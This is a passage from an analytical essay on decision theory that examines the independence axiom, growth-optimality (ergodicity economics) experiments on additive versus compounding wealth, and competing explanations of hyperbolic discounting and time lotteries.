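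Peters and Adamou exclude such packages from their theory by requiring the long-run growth rate to be the same on almost every path. Here the rate depends on how the first coin lands. Their ranking can be complete over the processes they allow, but most of the mixtures that the independence axiom covers are not among those processes.

An obvious repair is to rank packages by their expected long-run growth rate. The package with A then scores 6.5% and the package with B 6%. Independence holds because an expected value is linear in the probabilities. One commenter proposes something like this, treating each gamble as a lottery over growth rates. The repair is sensible but awkward for Peters and Adamou, because she will experience a growth rate of 3% or 10%, never 6.5%, and they object to expected utility on the same grounds.

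The repair also needs a common scale for wages, which grow by dollars a year, and investments, which grow by percentages. Another commenter describes a player who prefers any compounding growth to any additive growth. She prefers a dollar that grows by 1% a year to saving a million dollars in cash every year, and prefers those savings to a single dollar that never grows. She also prefers a gamble to the million a year, even if it gives her only a one-in-a-billion chance of the growing dollar and otherwise leaves her with the dollar that never grows. She satisfies independence, but breaks the axiom that no outcome is so good that any chance of it, however small, decides the choice.

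If an agent's utility of final outcomes is fixed, its preferences over plans satisfy independence, however much its policy changes. Ranking plans by long-run growth does not guarantee independence, and its implications depend on how the theorist extends the ranking to mixtures.

### Can redescription rescue everything?

Defenders of the axiom reply to Allais that someone who gets nothing under option 2 has missed a sure million and will be bitterly disappointed, whereas someone who gets nothing under option 3 largely expected it. If "nothing, with bitter disappointment" is a separate outcome, the usual choices are consistent with the axiom.

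*On The Independence Axiom* objects that if theorists may add feelings, context and history to the outcomes as needed, no behaviour could violate the axiom, and no one could use it to show that a choice is mistaken. The paper directs its criticism at an axiom about money and other tangible outcomes, which people's choices can contradict.

The philosopher John Broome accepts redescribing two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The diplomat's case meets this condition, since anyone would rather know Japanese in Tokyo than not. Disappointment also meets it if she would really feel it, because it is unpleasant. A bare label such as "nothing, when I could have chosen option 1" does not meet it unless she has some reason to mind the difference.

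The same test applies to wealth. A hundred dollars that she can go on investing differs from a hundred dollars at the end of play, and she can rationally value them differently. But once play is over and she has a hundred dollars to spend, she has no obvious reason to care whether the money came from wages or from compounding. The post proposes preferences over "dynamics-outcome pairs". On Broome's test, these are legitimate to the extent that the dynamics affect her future, and an ordinary utility function over whole plans already covers this.

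Broome's limit requires a judgement about which preferences are rational, and a follower of Hume, who faults a preference only for inconsistency or false belief, cannot make one. Faria considers Broome's version the most defensible form of redescription but still objects to it as a general solution. She argues that certainty and hope are properties of a whole gamble that arise only from all its outcomes together, so a model should represent them explicitly instead of hiding them in single outcomes. Redescription also faces a technical difficulty, because expected utility theory requires people to rank every lottery over the listed outcomes, including impossible ones such as a lottery that is certain to give "nothing, after only a 1% risk of nothing".

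Evidence can sometimes settle whether a redescription is true. A commenter on the post suggests running Allais's choices with the money going to a charity and the chooser never learning the result. She could then feel no disappointment, so if disappointment explains the pattern, the pattern should disappear. One reader answered that they would still choose the certain million and then the long shot at five million. That is only one person's guess about a hypothetical choice, and a charity may itself have more use for its first million than its fifth, but the design is good.

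### What a violation costs over time

The practical case against breaking the axiom comes from choices made in stages. According to Lotito, Howard Raiffa put Allais's problem in this form in 1968. Suppose a woman has the usual preferences and, if offered only that choice, would take a sure million over ten chances in eleven of five million. She holds option 4, which pays a million if the ball is red. A dealer offers to exchange it for option 3 for 1,000 dollars, and she agrees. If the ball is red, the dealer offers her the sure million back for another 1,000, and she agrees again. She is then 2,000 dollars poorer than if she had never traded. If the ball is white, she is 1,000 dollars poorer.

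If she would instead take the long shot over the sure million, the dealer can do the same with options 1 and 2. Gustafsson (2022) uses such arguments, known as money pumps, to defend every axiom of expected utility.

She can protect herself by looking ahead, because she will not pay for option 3 if she foresees that she would buy back the sure million. But foresight can also lead her to pay to avoid a choice. Suppose she already holds option 3 and knows that, if the ball is red, the dealer will offer her the sure million for free. She knows she would accept, though she now prefers to keep option 3. So she pays 1,000 dollars to have the dealer stay away, although she could have kept option 3 for nothing by refusing the offer. Elliott Thornley made this point in a comment on the post, and its author added a correction. The diplomat, by contrast, would pay to hear from the ministry early but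 would never pay to have fewer choices later.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) rejects the assumption in both stories that once the ball is red, she will choose as if the white balls had never existed. He argues that someone who violates independence has no reason to do this, because the risk she has already borne still matters to her. She preferred the long shot as part of a package with an 89% chance of nothing. She has now run that risk, so she still prefers the long shot and turns the dealer away. Edward McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* (1990) has a similar result, but there she chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if she would now prefer something else.

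Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that an agent must satisfy independence if she always carries out her plans and her choices depend only on what can still happen. Machina and McClennen keep the first condition and drop the second, so the dealer makes no money from their agents.

Gustafsson objects to resolute choice, in Thornley's summary, because the agent either acts against her own preferences when the time comes or has replaced them with new ones. This is a serious problem for McClennen, but less so for Machina, whose agent still wants the long shot when she chooses it. But Machina's agent must think that a danger now past gives her a reason to gamble, even though a stranger who was offered the same two prizes would take the sure million. Johanna Thoma, in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), argues that the money pump fails if the agent values the shape of a whole prospect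 for its own sake, because she then loses nothing that she cares about more. This seems right, but it saves the agent by adding a further basic preference about prospects as well as their outcomes.

*On The Independence Axiom* presents the growth-optimal player as naturally resolute because she plans for her whole trajectory and then sticks to the plan. A commenter asks for a case in which she sticks to it even though she would deviate if she chose afresh. Kelly betting on independent tosses is not such a case, because the best fraction of her wealth to stake is the same before and after every toss. She needs no resolve to follow the plan, and someone with logarithmic utility would bet the same way.

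However, a player who always used the function that fitted her present circumstances could end up reversing her own plans. Suppose she has 30 dollars, and on Monday she can make a single toss that wins 15 or loses 11. From Tuesday, everything she has will compound. On Sunday she considers the whole plan using the logarithm and decides to refuse the toss. On Monday her gains still add, so she uses the linear function and accepts. On Sunday she would have paid to avoid being offered the toss. She cannot use long-run growth to choose between the two answers, because one toss changes the sum she invests on Tuesday but not its growth rate.

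## Experiments that change how wealth evolves

Peters and Adamou predict that apparent utility functions depend on how wealth changes. To test this, experimenters have the same people choose gambles in an additive session, where results add, and a multiplicative session, where they compound. They then estimate each person's η separately for each session. If η is a fixed trait, each person's two estimates should be equal, though they may differ from other people's. If people maximise growth, everyone should have an η of 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative one.

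Most laboratory studies of risk can't test this because they offer single lotteries, which don't specify how wealth evolves. Haghani and Dewey came closer in 2017 by letting people bet a share of their money on a biased coin over many rounds. According to Skjold and colleagues, the average stake was about 15% of wealth, not far from the Kelly fraction of 20%. But the experiment had no additive version for comparison, so we can't tell whether people adapted to compounding or were just cautious.

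### Eighteen people in a brain scanner

*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) reports the first comparison of additive and multiplicative changes in wealth, conducted in Copenhagen. On each of two days, a participant received 1,000 Danish kroner (about 155 dollars) and watched as nine abstract images, shown one at a time, changed that sum. On the additive day, the changes ranged from a loss of 428 kroner to a gain of 428. On the multiplicative day, the worst image cut wealth by more than half and the best more than doubled it. The experimenters did not tell participants that the two days differed.

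Each participant then made 312 choices a day between two pairs of images. A fair coin would decide which image in the chosen pair took effect, but participants did not see the results. At the end of the day, the experimenters picked ten of the chosen gambles at random, applied them to the participant's wealth and paid out the total.

The estimates of η were 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. η rose in all 18 people, and the average rise of 1.00 matches the prediction of growth optimality.

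The raw choices support only part of this. In 25 of the 312 choices, a person with linear utility and a person with logarithmic utility would pick different gambles. Participants made the logarithmic choice 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day. They therefore changed their choices between days, but did not clearly favour the linear choice on the additive day, when it was growth-optimal. The near-zero η for that day depends on a model fitted to all 312 choices.

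Doctor and colleagues criticised a preliminary version of the study. They argued that the effects of multiplication are harder to judge, so people were less sure what they were choosing on the multiplicative day, and many people avoid gambles when they are unsure. They also objected that the analysis left out probability weighting, the tendency to treat a one-half chance as more or less than one half. That omission could help explain why both estimates were above the predicted values, but it explains the difference between the days less well, because every chance was one half on both days.

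Their objection to the limits on payment may be more serious than they suggest. Meder and colleagues paid between 0 and 2,000 kroner for each day. Suppose a participant expects these limits and cares only about her average payout. On the additive day, the floor and the ceiling are equally far from her 1,000 kroner, so their effects cancel and she looks risk-neutral. On the multiplicative day, she can never fall to zero, but a few lucky gambles would take her past 2,000, and anything above that is worthless to her. If the other nine gambles are as likely to raise her wealth as to lower it, a rough calculation gives her an apparent η of about 1. She would then show the predicted pattern without caring about growth. However, the published instructions do not mention the limits, so this explanation works only for participants who guessed that payouts would be capped.

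### Students with and without a clock

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, showed people the numbers instead of images. They analysed the answers of 81 economics students in Brussels, who each made 80 choices online. In all but ten choices, which were simple checks, the two bets had the same average result but one was riskier. About half the students saw a clock counting up beside each choice. The clock had no consequences and was there only to make them feel hurried.

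When gains add, two bets with the same average have the same growth rate, so growth optimality gives no reason to prefer either. When gains compound, wealth grows faster with the safer bet. For example, suppose one bet multiplies wealth by 1.3 or 0.8 and another multiplies it by 1.15 or 0.95. Both average 1.05, but wealth typically grows by 2.0% a round with the first and 4.5% with the second.

The clock made no difference in the additive setting. In the multiplicative setting, students with the clock chose the safer bet more often than those without it. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues conclude that intuitive choices follow long-run growth more closely than deliberate ones.

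This is weak support for growth optimality, because anyone who dislikes risk would also choose the safer bet in either setting. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues compared hurried with unhurried students within each setting. They did not directly test whether a person's caution changes between settings, because they thought risk was too hard to compare across them. The prizes also encouraged risk-taking. Only the six students with the most money at the end won anything, so each of the 81 students may have needed a lucky run more than a good typical result. Students with time to think may have realized this. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues suggest instead that the students were influenced by their training in expected values, but that training gives no reason to prefer the riskier of two bets with the same average.

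### The 2026 experiment

Skjold and colleagues registered their design and planned analyses before collecting data. They kept the images and changed much of the rest.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | 312 | 160 |
| Wealth visible while choosing | No | Yes |
| Choices that affected final wealth | 10 | All |
| Estimated η, additive session | 0.15 | 0.10 |
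| Estimated η, multiplicative session | 1.15 | 1.06 |

The participants were 18 to 48 years old and had no training in finance, mathematics or related subjects. They started each session with 1,000 points, and their wealth was always on the screen. They saw each image about 15 times and, between rounds of learning, had to say which of two images was better. Skjold and colleagues excluded eight people who got fewer than 80% of these questions right.

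In the main task, participants had 2.2 seconds to choose between two pairs of images. A coin toss then picked one image from the chosen pair, and their points changed immediately. If they did not choose in time, they got the worst image available. The bonus was proportional to final points and averaged 500 kroner.

In every choice, one pair of images had the better good result and the other had the better bad result. With nine images, this leaves 126 possible choices. Each is between a wide gamble, made of the best and worst of four images, and a narrow gamble, made of the other two. In one choice from the additive session, the wide gamble could win 440.5 points or lose 305.5, and the narrow one could win 108.5 or lose 49. The wide gamble gains 67.5 points on average and the narrow one 29.75, so a growth-optimal player takes the wide one. Someone with logarithmic utility and 1,000 points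 takes the narrow one, because the product of its two possible final totals (1,108.5 × 951) is larger than that of the wide one (1,440.5 × 694.5).

But with more than about 1,712 points, she would take the wide gamble too. In *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles*, Price and Connaughton (2023) found the same problem in simulations. As wealth rises, players with different values of η begin to make the same choices, so an observer can no longer tell them apart. Skjold and colleagues therefore intervened when a participant's wealth became too high or too low.

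They planned to stop once the data were at least ten times more likely under one hypothesis than the other, and reached that point with 58 people. The group's η was 0.10 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.27) in the additive session and 1.06 (0.66 to 1.46) in the multiplicative session. Differences in luck, final wealth or the size of the swings did not explain the rise, which also appeared in each half of the session.

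These results answer several criticisms of the first experiment. Participants knew their wealth, every choice counted, and the learning phase no longer left out sequences that took wealth too high or too low. Growth optimality also predicted both values in advance, whereas a theory that lets η vary from person to person predicts neither.

### How much people still differ

Everyone's estimated η rose from the additive to the multiplicative session. The average rise was 5.98 times its standard deviation across people, a very large effect for a psychological experiment. Both results depend partly on how Skjold and colleagues estimated η for each person.

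A person's 160 choices give only a noisy estimate. The main analysis therefore used partial pooling, which pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when that person's data are less informative. This usually makes individual estimates more accurate, but it also makes people look more alike.

Suppose the average rise is 0.96, but one woman's own choices suggest a fall of 0.20. If the model gives her data a weight of one fifth and the average the rest, her estimate becomes a rise of 0.73. If the rises have a standard deviation of 0.80 when estimated separately, the same weighting reduces it to 0.16. The effect size then grows from 1.2 to 6.0, although the average rise stays the same. The weight is invented, but this kind of weighting generally reduces the spread and increases the effect size. A rise in everyone's estimate is therefore weaker evidence than it would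 be if each estimate came only from that person's choices.

The estimates made without pooling also show a clear increase, and the two intervals for the group do not overlap, so pooling did not create the average rise. But pooling does weaken the conclusion that session type matters much more than differences between people, because it reduces those differences.

Even so, people who were more cautious than others in the additive session tended to be more cautious in the multiplicative session too, with a correlation of 0.44 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.63). Pulling each session's estimates towards its own average should not by itself produce such a correlation. Strict growth optimality doesn't predict it either, since everyone should have the same η within each session. Letting each person multiply the growth-optimal η by her own degree of caution wouldn't explain it, because everyone's η would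 still be zero in the additive session.

Standard risk-taking questionnaires, age, sex and income did not predict these differences. The only useful predictor of a person's η in one session was her η in the other. Skjold and colleagues conclude that a complete theory must account for both how wealth changes and stable differences between people.

### Knowing only the order of the images

The choice of images in the published designs allows another explanation, which these experiments did not test. In 2021, the nine images changed wealth by evenly spaced amounts in kroner on the additive day, and by factors with evenly spaced logarithms on the multiplicative day. Suppose a participant learned only the images' order, numbered them from 1 to 9, and always chose the pair with the higher total. She would have picked the gamble with the higher growth rate on both days without knowing whether changes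 to her wealth added or compounded.

The 2026 images are less evenly spaced, but the rule works almost as well. The two gambles have different totals in 92 of the 126 possible choices, and in all 92, in both sessions, the gamble with the higher total has the higher growth rate. For example, the second, fourth, seventh and eighth images in the multiplicative session multiply wealth by 0.583, 0.841, 1.446 and 1.739. The wide gamble pairs the second and eighth images, for a total of 10, and the narrow one pairs the fourth and seventh, for a total of 11. Someone following the rule would therefore pick the narrow gamble. Someone maximizing growth would too, because 0.841 × 1.446 is more than 0.583 × 1.739. Someone with linear utility would pick the wide gamble, which has the higher average.

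Skjold and colleagues checked that participants were equally good at picking the better of two images in both sessions. As they note, participants could pass that test by learning only how the images ranked. They also ruled out some simple habits, such as staying with the same side of the screen after a win, but this does not rule out adding up ranks. Adding up ranks would be natural for people with 2.2 seconds to answer. If participants did this, it would fit poorly with the claim that they understood intuitively how to make their wealth grow.

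### One utility function with many bets ahead

The rival theory in the 2026 study, which Skjold and colleagues call the "EUT model", gives each person one isoelastic utility curve and applies it to their points at every trial. Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that this is a specific interpretation of expected utility theory, and the experiment is strong evidence against that interpretation. But participants could not spend their points between trials, so expected utility theory would normally attach utility to the final payout, and points held during the session would have utility only through their effect on that payout.

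Doctor and colleagues made this objection to the first experiment. In the supplement to their preprint, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019), Meder and colleagues grant that the estimated utility of such a forward-looking person would change between sessions even though her actual utility did not. They cite Adam Goldstein's calculation for a person with logarithmic utility who faces repeated additive bets. Her apparent η falls only from 1 to 0.98 if she looks two trials ahead, and by about 5% if she looks four trials ahead. They argue that nobody could look much further, because each trial could lead to more than 600 situations and participants did not know which gambles were coming or how many.

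This is a good argument against detailed planning, but a person may need only a rough idea that many favourable bets remain. Samuelson's colleague did not work through every possible sequence before deciding that he would like to bet on a hundred tosses. In the 2026 experiment, participants also knew their current wealth and saw every result.

How far could rough foresight go? The following is a calculation about a simplified player, not an experimental finding. She has logarithmic utility of her final points. In the multiplicative session, her apparent η is 1 however many trials remain, because logarithmic utility is myopic when gains compound. In the additive session, suppose she has x points and is sure that later trials will add G more. Her derived utility is ln(x + G), so for small gambles her apparent η is

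$$\eta_{\text{apparent}}=\frac{x}{x+G}.$$

If all 126 choices are equally common, a player who always takes the gamble with the higher average gains about 31 points a trial. The table gives the resulting η for a player with 1,000 points.

| Additive trials left | Expected later gain (points) | Apparent η |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 4,960 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 2,480 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 620 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

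She looks much less cautious than in the multiplicative session, even though her utility function is the same in both. A rise in η between the sessions therefore can't by itself distinguish growth optimality from expected utility.

The size of the rise is harder for her to match. At a steady 1,000 points, her apparent η averages about 0.36 over the session, above the group interval's upper end of 0.27. The table also leaves out risk. If she expects to finish with either 3,000 or 7,000 points instead of 5,000 for certain, her η is 0.28 instead of 0.20. If later trials bring no gain on average and leave her with 500 or 1,500 points, it is 1.67, because unavoidable risk makes her more careful about taking other risks.

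In the actual task, three bad results in a row could wipe out 1,000 points, which would deter anyone with logarithmic utility from gambling. But nobody could receive a negative payout, which makes gambling more attractive. Foresight could therefore make such a person nearly risk-neutral, but only if they expected good results and felt protected from the worst ones.

If this explanation were right, a forward-looking player who knows roughly when the session will end should become more cautious as it goes on, but Skjold and colleagues found the same shift in both halves. The explanation also requires utility to curve strongly over a bonus that averaged about 75 dollars, which is plausible only if participants judged the bonus separately from their savings.

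### Varying the number of trials left

A better experiment would tell participants how many trials remain and vary that number, while keeping their wealth and the gambles the same. Under growth optimality, η should stay at 0 in the additive session and 1 in the multiplicative session. As the last trial approaches, a forward-looking player with isoelastic utility and favourable bets ahead should show a constant η in the multiplicative session but a rising η in the additive session.

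The last trial gives the sharpest comparison. Suppose a participant has 1,000 points in both sessions and must choose between a wide gamble, which leaves her with 1,440.5 or 694.5 points, and a narrow one, which leaves her with 1,108.5 or 951. Because the possible payouts and their odds are the same in both sessions, anyone who maximises the expected utility of her payout must make the same choice twice, whatever her utility function, unless she is indifferent. If people apply the growth-optimal function at every trial, as the 2026 analysis assumes, they should take the wide gamble in the additive session and the narrow one in the multiplicative session.

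The experimenter should print the possible results in points, so that participants do not have to rely on the order of the images. Wealth should also stay low enough that different values of η lead to different choices, as Price and Connaughton's simulations suggest. Their simulations include ways of changing wealth that lie between adding and multiplying. An experiment could use these to test whether η also takes values between 0 and 1 where growth optimality predicts this.

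If people did switch on the last trial, no utility function of the payout alone could explain it. They might still be following a habit from the earlier trials, so some participants should read how wealth changes in that session and then make only the final choice. If people didn't switch, a defender of growth optimality could reply that the theory was never meant for a bet that won't be repeated. The defender would then need to specify how many trials must remain before the theory applies.

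## Impatience: a taste, or a response to risk and growth?

Most people would rather have 100 dollars today than 100 dollars in a month, and many would take 100 today over 120 next week. Economists describe such choices with a *discount function*, which gives the present value of a dollar received after a delay t. Under *exponential* discounting, that value is e^(−rt), so each day of delay reduces the value by the same percentage. Under *hyperbolic* discounting, it is 1/(1 + kt), so the first few days reduce the value by a larger percentage than later ones.

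An exponential discounter who compares two rewards five days apart makes the same choice however far off they are. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer the larger reward while both are distant and switch to the smaller one when it gets close, a preference reversal. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, borrow an example about tax returns. In February, most people would choose seven hours of paperwork on April 1 over eight hours on April 15. As April 1 approaches, many would rather put it off until April 15.

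Economists usually treat a person's discount function as a taste. Biologists and some economists have tried to derive it from the risks of waiting, or from what else the person could do with the time.

### A reward that may vanish

A delayed reward may never arrive, because the person who promised it goes bankrupt or another animal eats the food first. If such losses occur at a known, constant rate λ per day (the hazard rate), the reward survives t days with probability e^(−λt), and someone who cares only about her average reward should discount exponentially.

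In 1998 the biologist Peter Sozou asked what she should do if the rate is constant but she doesn't know it. Suppose she considers high rates less likely than low ones, following an exponential distribution with mean k. She then averages the chance of survival over all the possible rates, a calculation that *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* sets out:

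$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\;e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+kt}.$$

The discount curve is a hyperbola. The percentage of a reward's value lost with each extra day of delay falls over time because risky promises tend to fail early, so those that last are mostly safe. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) show in *Why wait?* that the curve gets closer to an exponential as the person becomes more certain of the rate at which promises fail.

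Let k be 0.1 a day, and let her choose between 100 dollars and 120 dollars five days later.

| When she values the rewards | 100 dollars | 120 dollars, five days later |
|---|---|---|
| Today, if the 100 is due today | 100 | 80 |
| Today, if the 100 is due in 30 days | 25 | 26.7 |
| On day 30, if both promises have survived | 100 | 106.7 |

She takes the 100 if it is due today, but plans to wait for the 120 if both rewards are a month further off. She keeps to that plan on day 30, because by then she has learned that the hazard rate is probably low. Her estimate of it has fallen from 0.1 to 0.1/(1 + 0.1 × 30) = 0.025 a day, so the later reward has an 89% chance of surviving five more days and is worth 106.7 dollars. Someone with a hyperbolic *taste* would reverse their preference on day 30, because they would apply the original curve again, value the later reward at 80 dollars and take the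 100.

The two explanations make the same predictions about separate offers made today, but different ones about a single offer followed over time. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that researchers use "hyperbolic discounting" for both patterns, and that Sozou's model cannot explain the tax example. They add that the model predicts the opposite, because someone whose hazard estimate has fallen should be even more determined to keep to her plan. This is slightly overstated, because although the gap in value between the two rewards grows from 1.7 to 6.7 dollars, the later one is worth 1.067 times the earlier one on both dates. Her original plan already allowed for what she would learn if the promises survived.

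The hazard may also be too small to explain observed discounting. Death is the one risk that applies to every delayed reward, and Tannira and Bettencourt cite findings that it explains only a tenth to a hundredth of the discounting seen in people and animals. At around 65, an American's chance of dying within a year is roughly 1% to 1.6%, which would justify asking for about two cents extra to wait five days for $100. Broken promises may be far more common than death, but that claim needs separate evidence, as does the claim that an unseen threshold explains a cautious bet.

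### A reward that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin get a real reversal by making the date of the reward uncertain. In their example, a blackbird can wait for raspberries or for blackberries, which are more nourishing but usually ripen later. Either fruit may ripen early, and a flock of crows may eat all the fruit before the blackbird can.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and ripen by day 10, and the blackberries are worth 115 and ripen by day 15. As judged at the start, each fruit has a 5% chance of ripening on any given day before its final date. The crows arrive at a rate of 5% a day. The table gives the value of waiting for each fruit if neither has ripened and the crows have not come.

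| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.7 | 74.3 |
| 5 | 81.4 | 83.6 |
| 8 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 95.7 |

The bird should start by waiting for the blackberries and switch to the raspberries on about day 8. Part of the blackberries' initial appeal was the chance that they would ripen early, and that chance shrinks each day. The raspberries' chance of ripening early shrinks too, but the bird loses less because they are a smaller prize and nearly due anyway. It has no reason to prevent itself from switching, since switching is part of the best policy.

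The reversal requires the bird to know that the other fruit is still unripe. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that it can watch only one bush, and that ripe fruit on the other will be gone before it gets there. But their proof compares the two fruits on the condition that neither has ripened. A bird that has watched only the blackberries for eight days must allow for a 40% chance that the raspberries have already ripened and gone. The raspberries are then worth only about 55 to it, so it should stay at the blackberries.

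Pigeons also change their minds, even when their food arrives on schedule. In experiments begun by Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green in 1972 and George Ainslie in 1974, pigeons chose between a small early meal and a larger late one, and could change their choice before the early meal arrived. Many that first chose the larger meal switched to the smaller. Pecking a third key removed the option to switch. Few pigeons pecked it often in early rounds, but many of those that kept switching learned to use it.

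Dasgupta and Maskin explain this by evolution. Birds inherited an urge that suits the uncertain timing of food in nature, and they can learn to restrain it when it repeatedly makes them miss a meal. This explanation fits the pigeons' behaviour well, though someone would still have to check that food in the wild arrives in the required pattern. It also implies that the laboratory pigeon has an urge that its present problem does not justify. Past problems may explain where the urge came from, but to explain the pigeon's choice today we have to take the urge as given.

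### Waiting as lost growth

Waiting can also be a disadvantage because it delays the next opportunity. In *Microfoundations of Discounting* (2019), Adamou, Berman and colleagues apply growth optimality to payments whose size and date are certain. A person chooses between an earlier payment, after a wait H, and a later one, after a further wait D. She picks the one that makes her wealth grow faster. The discount function is the ratio of the earlier payment to the later one at which the two growth rates are equal.

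To calculate these rates, Adamou and colleagues need to know whether wealth grows additively or compounds, and when the person can make her next decision. A day labourer chooses a new job every evening, however early she finished the last one, while a freelancer can start a new project as soon as she is paid for the old one. The four combinations give four kinds of discounting, where r is the rate at which existing wealth compounds.

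| | Wealth adds | Wealth compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Next decision on a fixed date | None | e^(−rD) |
| Next decision when paid | 1/(1 + D/H) | About e^(−rD)/(1 + D/H) for small payments |

The exponential in the top row comes from ordinary interest. If 100 dollars in the bank would grow to more than the later payment by the later date, she should take the 100. The hyperbola in the bottom row comes from comparing dollars per day. If she can have 100 dollars in 30 days or 120 in 35, the rates are 3.33 and 3.43 dollars a day, so she prefers to wait. When the payments are 5 and 10 days away, the rates are 20 and 12, so she prefers the 100. Her preference switches when the earlier payment is 25 days away. Unlike the k in an ordinary hyperbola, 1/H is not free to vary from person to person, so an experiment could refute the theory.

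Adamou and colleagues hold that a person's basic preference, for faster growth, never reverses. However, a freelancer who acts on the formula can end up with slower growth. Suppose that every time she finishes a job, she can choose between one that pays 100 dollars after 30 days and one that pays 120 after 35. She starts on the longer job. Ten days later, if she can still switch, the formula gives 100/20 = 5.00 dollars a day for the shorter job and 120/25 = 4.80 for the longer one, so she switches. But if she does this every time, she earns 100 dollars every 30 days, which is less than if she had never switched. The formula misleads her because its result of 5.00 dollars a day would be right only if she could keep earning 100 dollars every 20 days. Staying on the longer job brings in 20 dollars more and delays her future earnings by five days, which costs her about 17 dollars.

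They admit that their growth rates assume she can repeat the choice, and that this becomes unrealistic when the earlier payment is very close. If that payment is due immediately, H is zero and the payment's growth rate is infinite, so she should prefer one cent now to a million dollars tomorrow. This is a serious gap, because many experiments on impatience offer money today. The freelancer's case shows that the difficulty can begin weeks before the payment is due.

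The compounding version also predicts that richer people will be more patient. In one example, a person can have 1,000 dollars in a year or 2,500 in two years, and existing wealth earns 3%. Someone with 500 dollars should take the earlier payment, and someone with 5,500 should wait. Surveys find that richer people discount less, but this could have other causes. Patient people may save more and so become richer. Or, as Tannira and Bettencourt argue, people who can barely cover their basic needs may be unable to give up anything now, so they would look very impatient in a standard test even if their pure time preference were the same as everyone else's.

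They argue more generally that a person should wait as long as the reward grows faster than she discounts it, so her choices reveal only the difference between the two rates. Someone who refuses to wait for food may be impatient, or may expect the food to spoil.

### Payments with an uncertain date

Uncertain dates provide a sharper test. Suppose a woman discounts by 10% a week and can receive 100 dollars either in five weeks or on an uncertain date, equally likely to be one week or nine weeks away. The certain date is worth 59.0 dollars to her today. The gamble is worth the average of 90.0 and 38.7, which is 64.4, so she should gamble. Both exponential and hyperbolic discount curves flatten as the delay grows, so receiving the money four weeks earlier adds more value than receiving it four weeks later takes away. Standard theory therefore predicts that everyone who discounts in either way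 will seek risk over dates, even if they avoid it over money. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) proves the same for someone who discounts only because the reward may vanish, with a risk per week that stays constant.

In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction with real payments and found that almost everyone violated it. They also proved that no theory in a very broad class can allow even one violation without giving up another natural principle. Roughly, the principle is that when a coin flip decides which of two prizes a person gets, she should want the larger prize paired with the earlier date.

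Berman and Kirstein (2021), in *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries*, offer growth optimality as an alternative. If the woman repeated her choice forever, both options would pay 100 dollars every five weeks on average, so she should be indifferent. They test this against data from two earlier experiments. In one, 37% to 73% of DeJarnette and colleagues' 196 students chose the less risky date, depending on the question. In the other, Selçuk Onay and Ayse Öncüler (2007) asked 55 economics students about hypothetical gains. Of these students, 22% preferred a certain date when the average wait was nine months, 62% when it was six months and 75% when it was two.

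These results count against standard theory but give little support to growth optimality. People who are indifferent could choose in any proportion, and Berman and Kirstein accept that the data neither support nor refute their prediction. They suggest making the average dates differ, so that growth optimality favours one option. That would help if the dates were chosen so that the two theories predict different choices. If the certain payment came after four weeks instead of five, both theories would favour it, because with ordinary discounting at 10% a week it would be worth 65.6 dollars, against 64.4 for the other option. At four and a half weeks, growth optimality would still favour the certain payment, but discounting would favour the other option.

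Ranking options by average payment divided by average wait can also violate the independence axiom, as Berman and Kirstein acknowledge for payments of different sizes. Under this rule, 10 dollars in one week (10 a week) beats 90 dollars in ten weeks (9 a week). Now suppose a fair coin is flipped after the choice, and tails replaces the chosen option with 100 dollars in 100 weeks. The first option now averages 55 dollars in 50.5 weeks (about 1.09 a week) and the second 95 dollars in 55 weeks (about 1.73 a week), so the ranking reverses. The reversal makes sense for someone who will repeat the gamble forever, because the long waits take up most of her time whichever option she chooses, but it is hard to justify for someone who will face the gamble once.

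### When experimenters control the risk

If people discount later rewards because they doubt they will be paid, reassuring them should make them more patient. In *Perceived reward certainty in the assessment of delay discounting* (2025), Downey, Alvarez and colleagues told about half of 370 participants that every reward was 100% certain and told the rest nothing about certainty. The reassured group thought the rewards more certain but discounted them no less. In both groups, people who felt surer of being paid were more patient, though this could be because trusting people are also patient for other reasons. The test is not decisive, since even the reassured participants thought later rewards less certain than early ones.

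Adding risk has a larger effect. Reddinger (2024), in *Temptation*, describes a 1995 experiment in which Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma asked people to choose between a hypothetical $50 and $55 four weeks later. Most people took the $50 when it was immediate and certain, but chose the $55 when both payments were delayed by another six months. When each payment had only a 50% chance of being made, most people chose the $55 both with and without the added delay.

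A known one-half chance should make no difference to someone who multiplies amounts by probabilities, because it halves both values. Epper and Fehr-Duda (2024), in *Risk in Time*, explain the pattern by assuming that something may always go wrong before a future payment and that people overreact to the step from certainty to a small risk. Suppose, for example, that every four weeks of waiting bring a 5% chance of losing the payment. Suppose also that a person with no other kind of impatience gives a chance p the weight exp(−√(−ln p)), one of the functions they discuss.

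| Choice | Value of 50 dollars | Value of 55 dollars | People who chose 50 in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now or in 4 weeks, certain | 50.0 | 43.9 | 82% |
| In 26 or 30 weeks, certain | 28.1 | 29.6 | 37% |
| Now or in 4 weeks, one-half chance | 21.7 | 23.2 | 39% |
| In 26 or 30 weeks, one-half chance | 18.2 | 19.5 | 33% |

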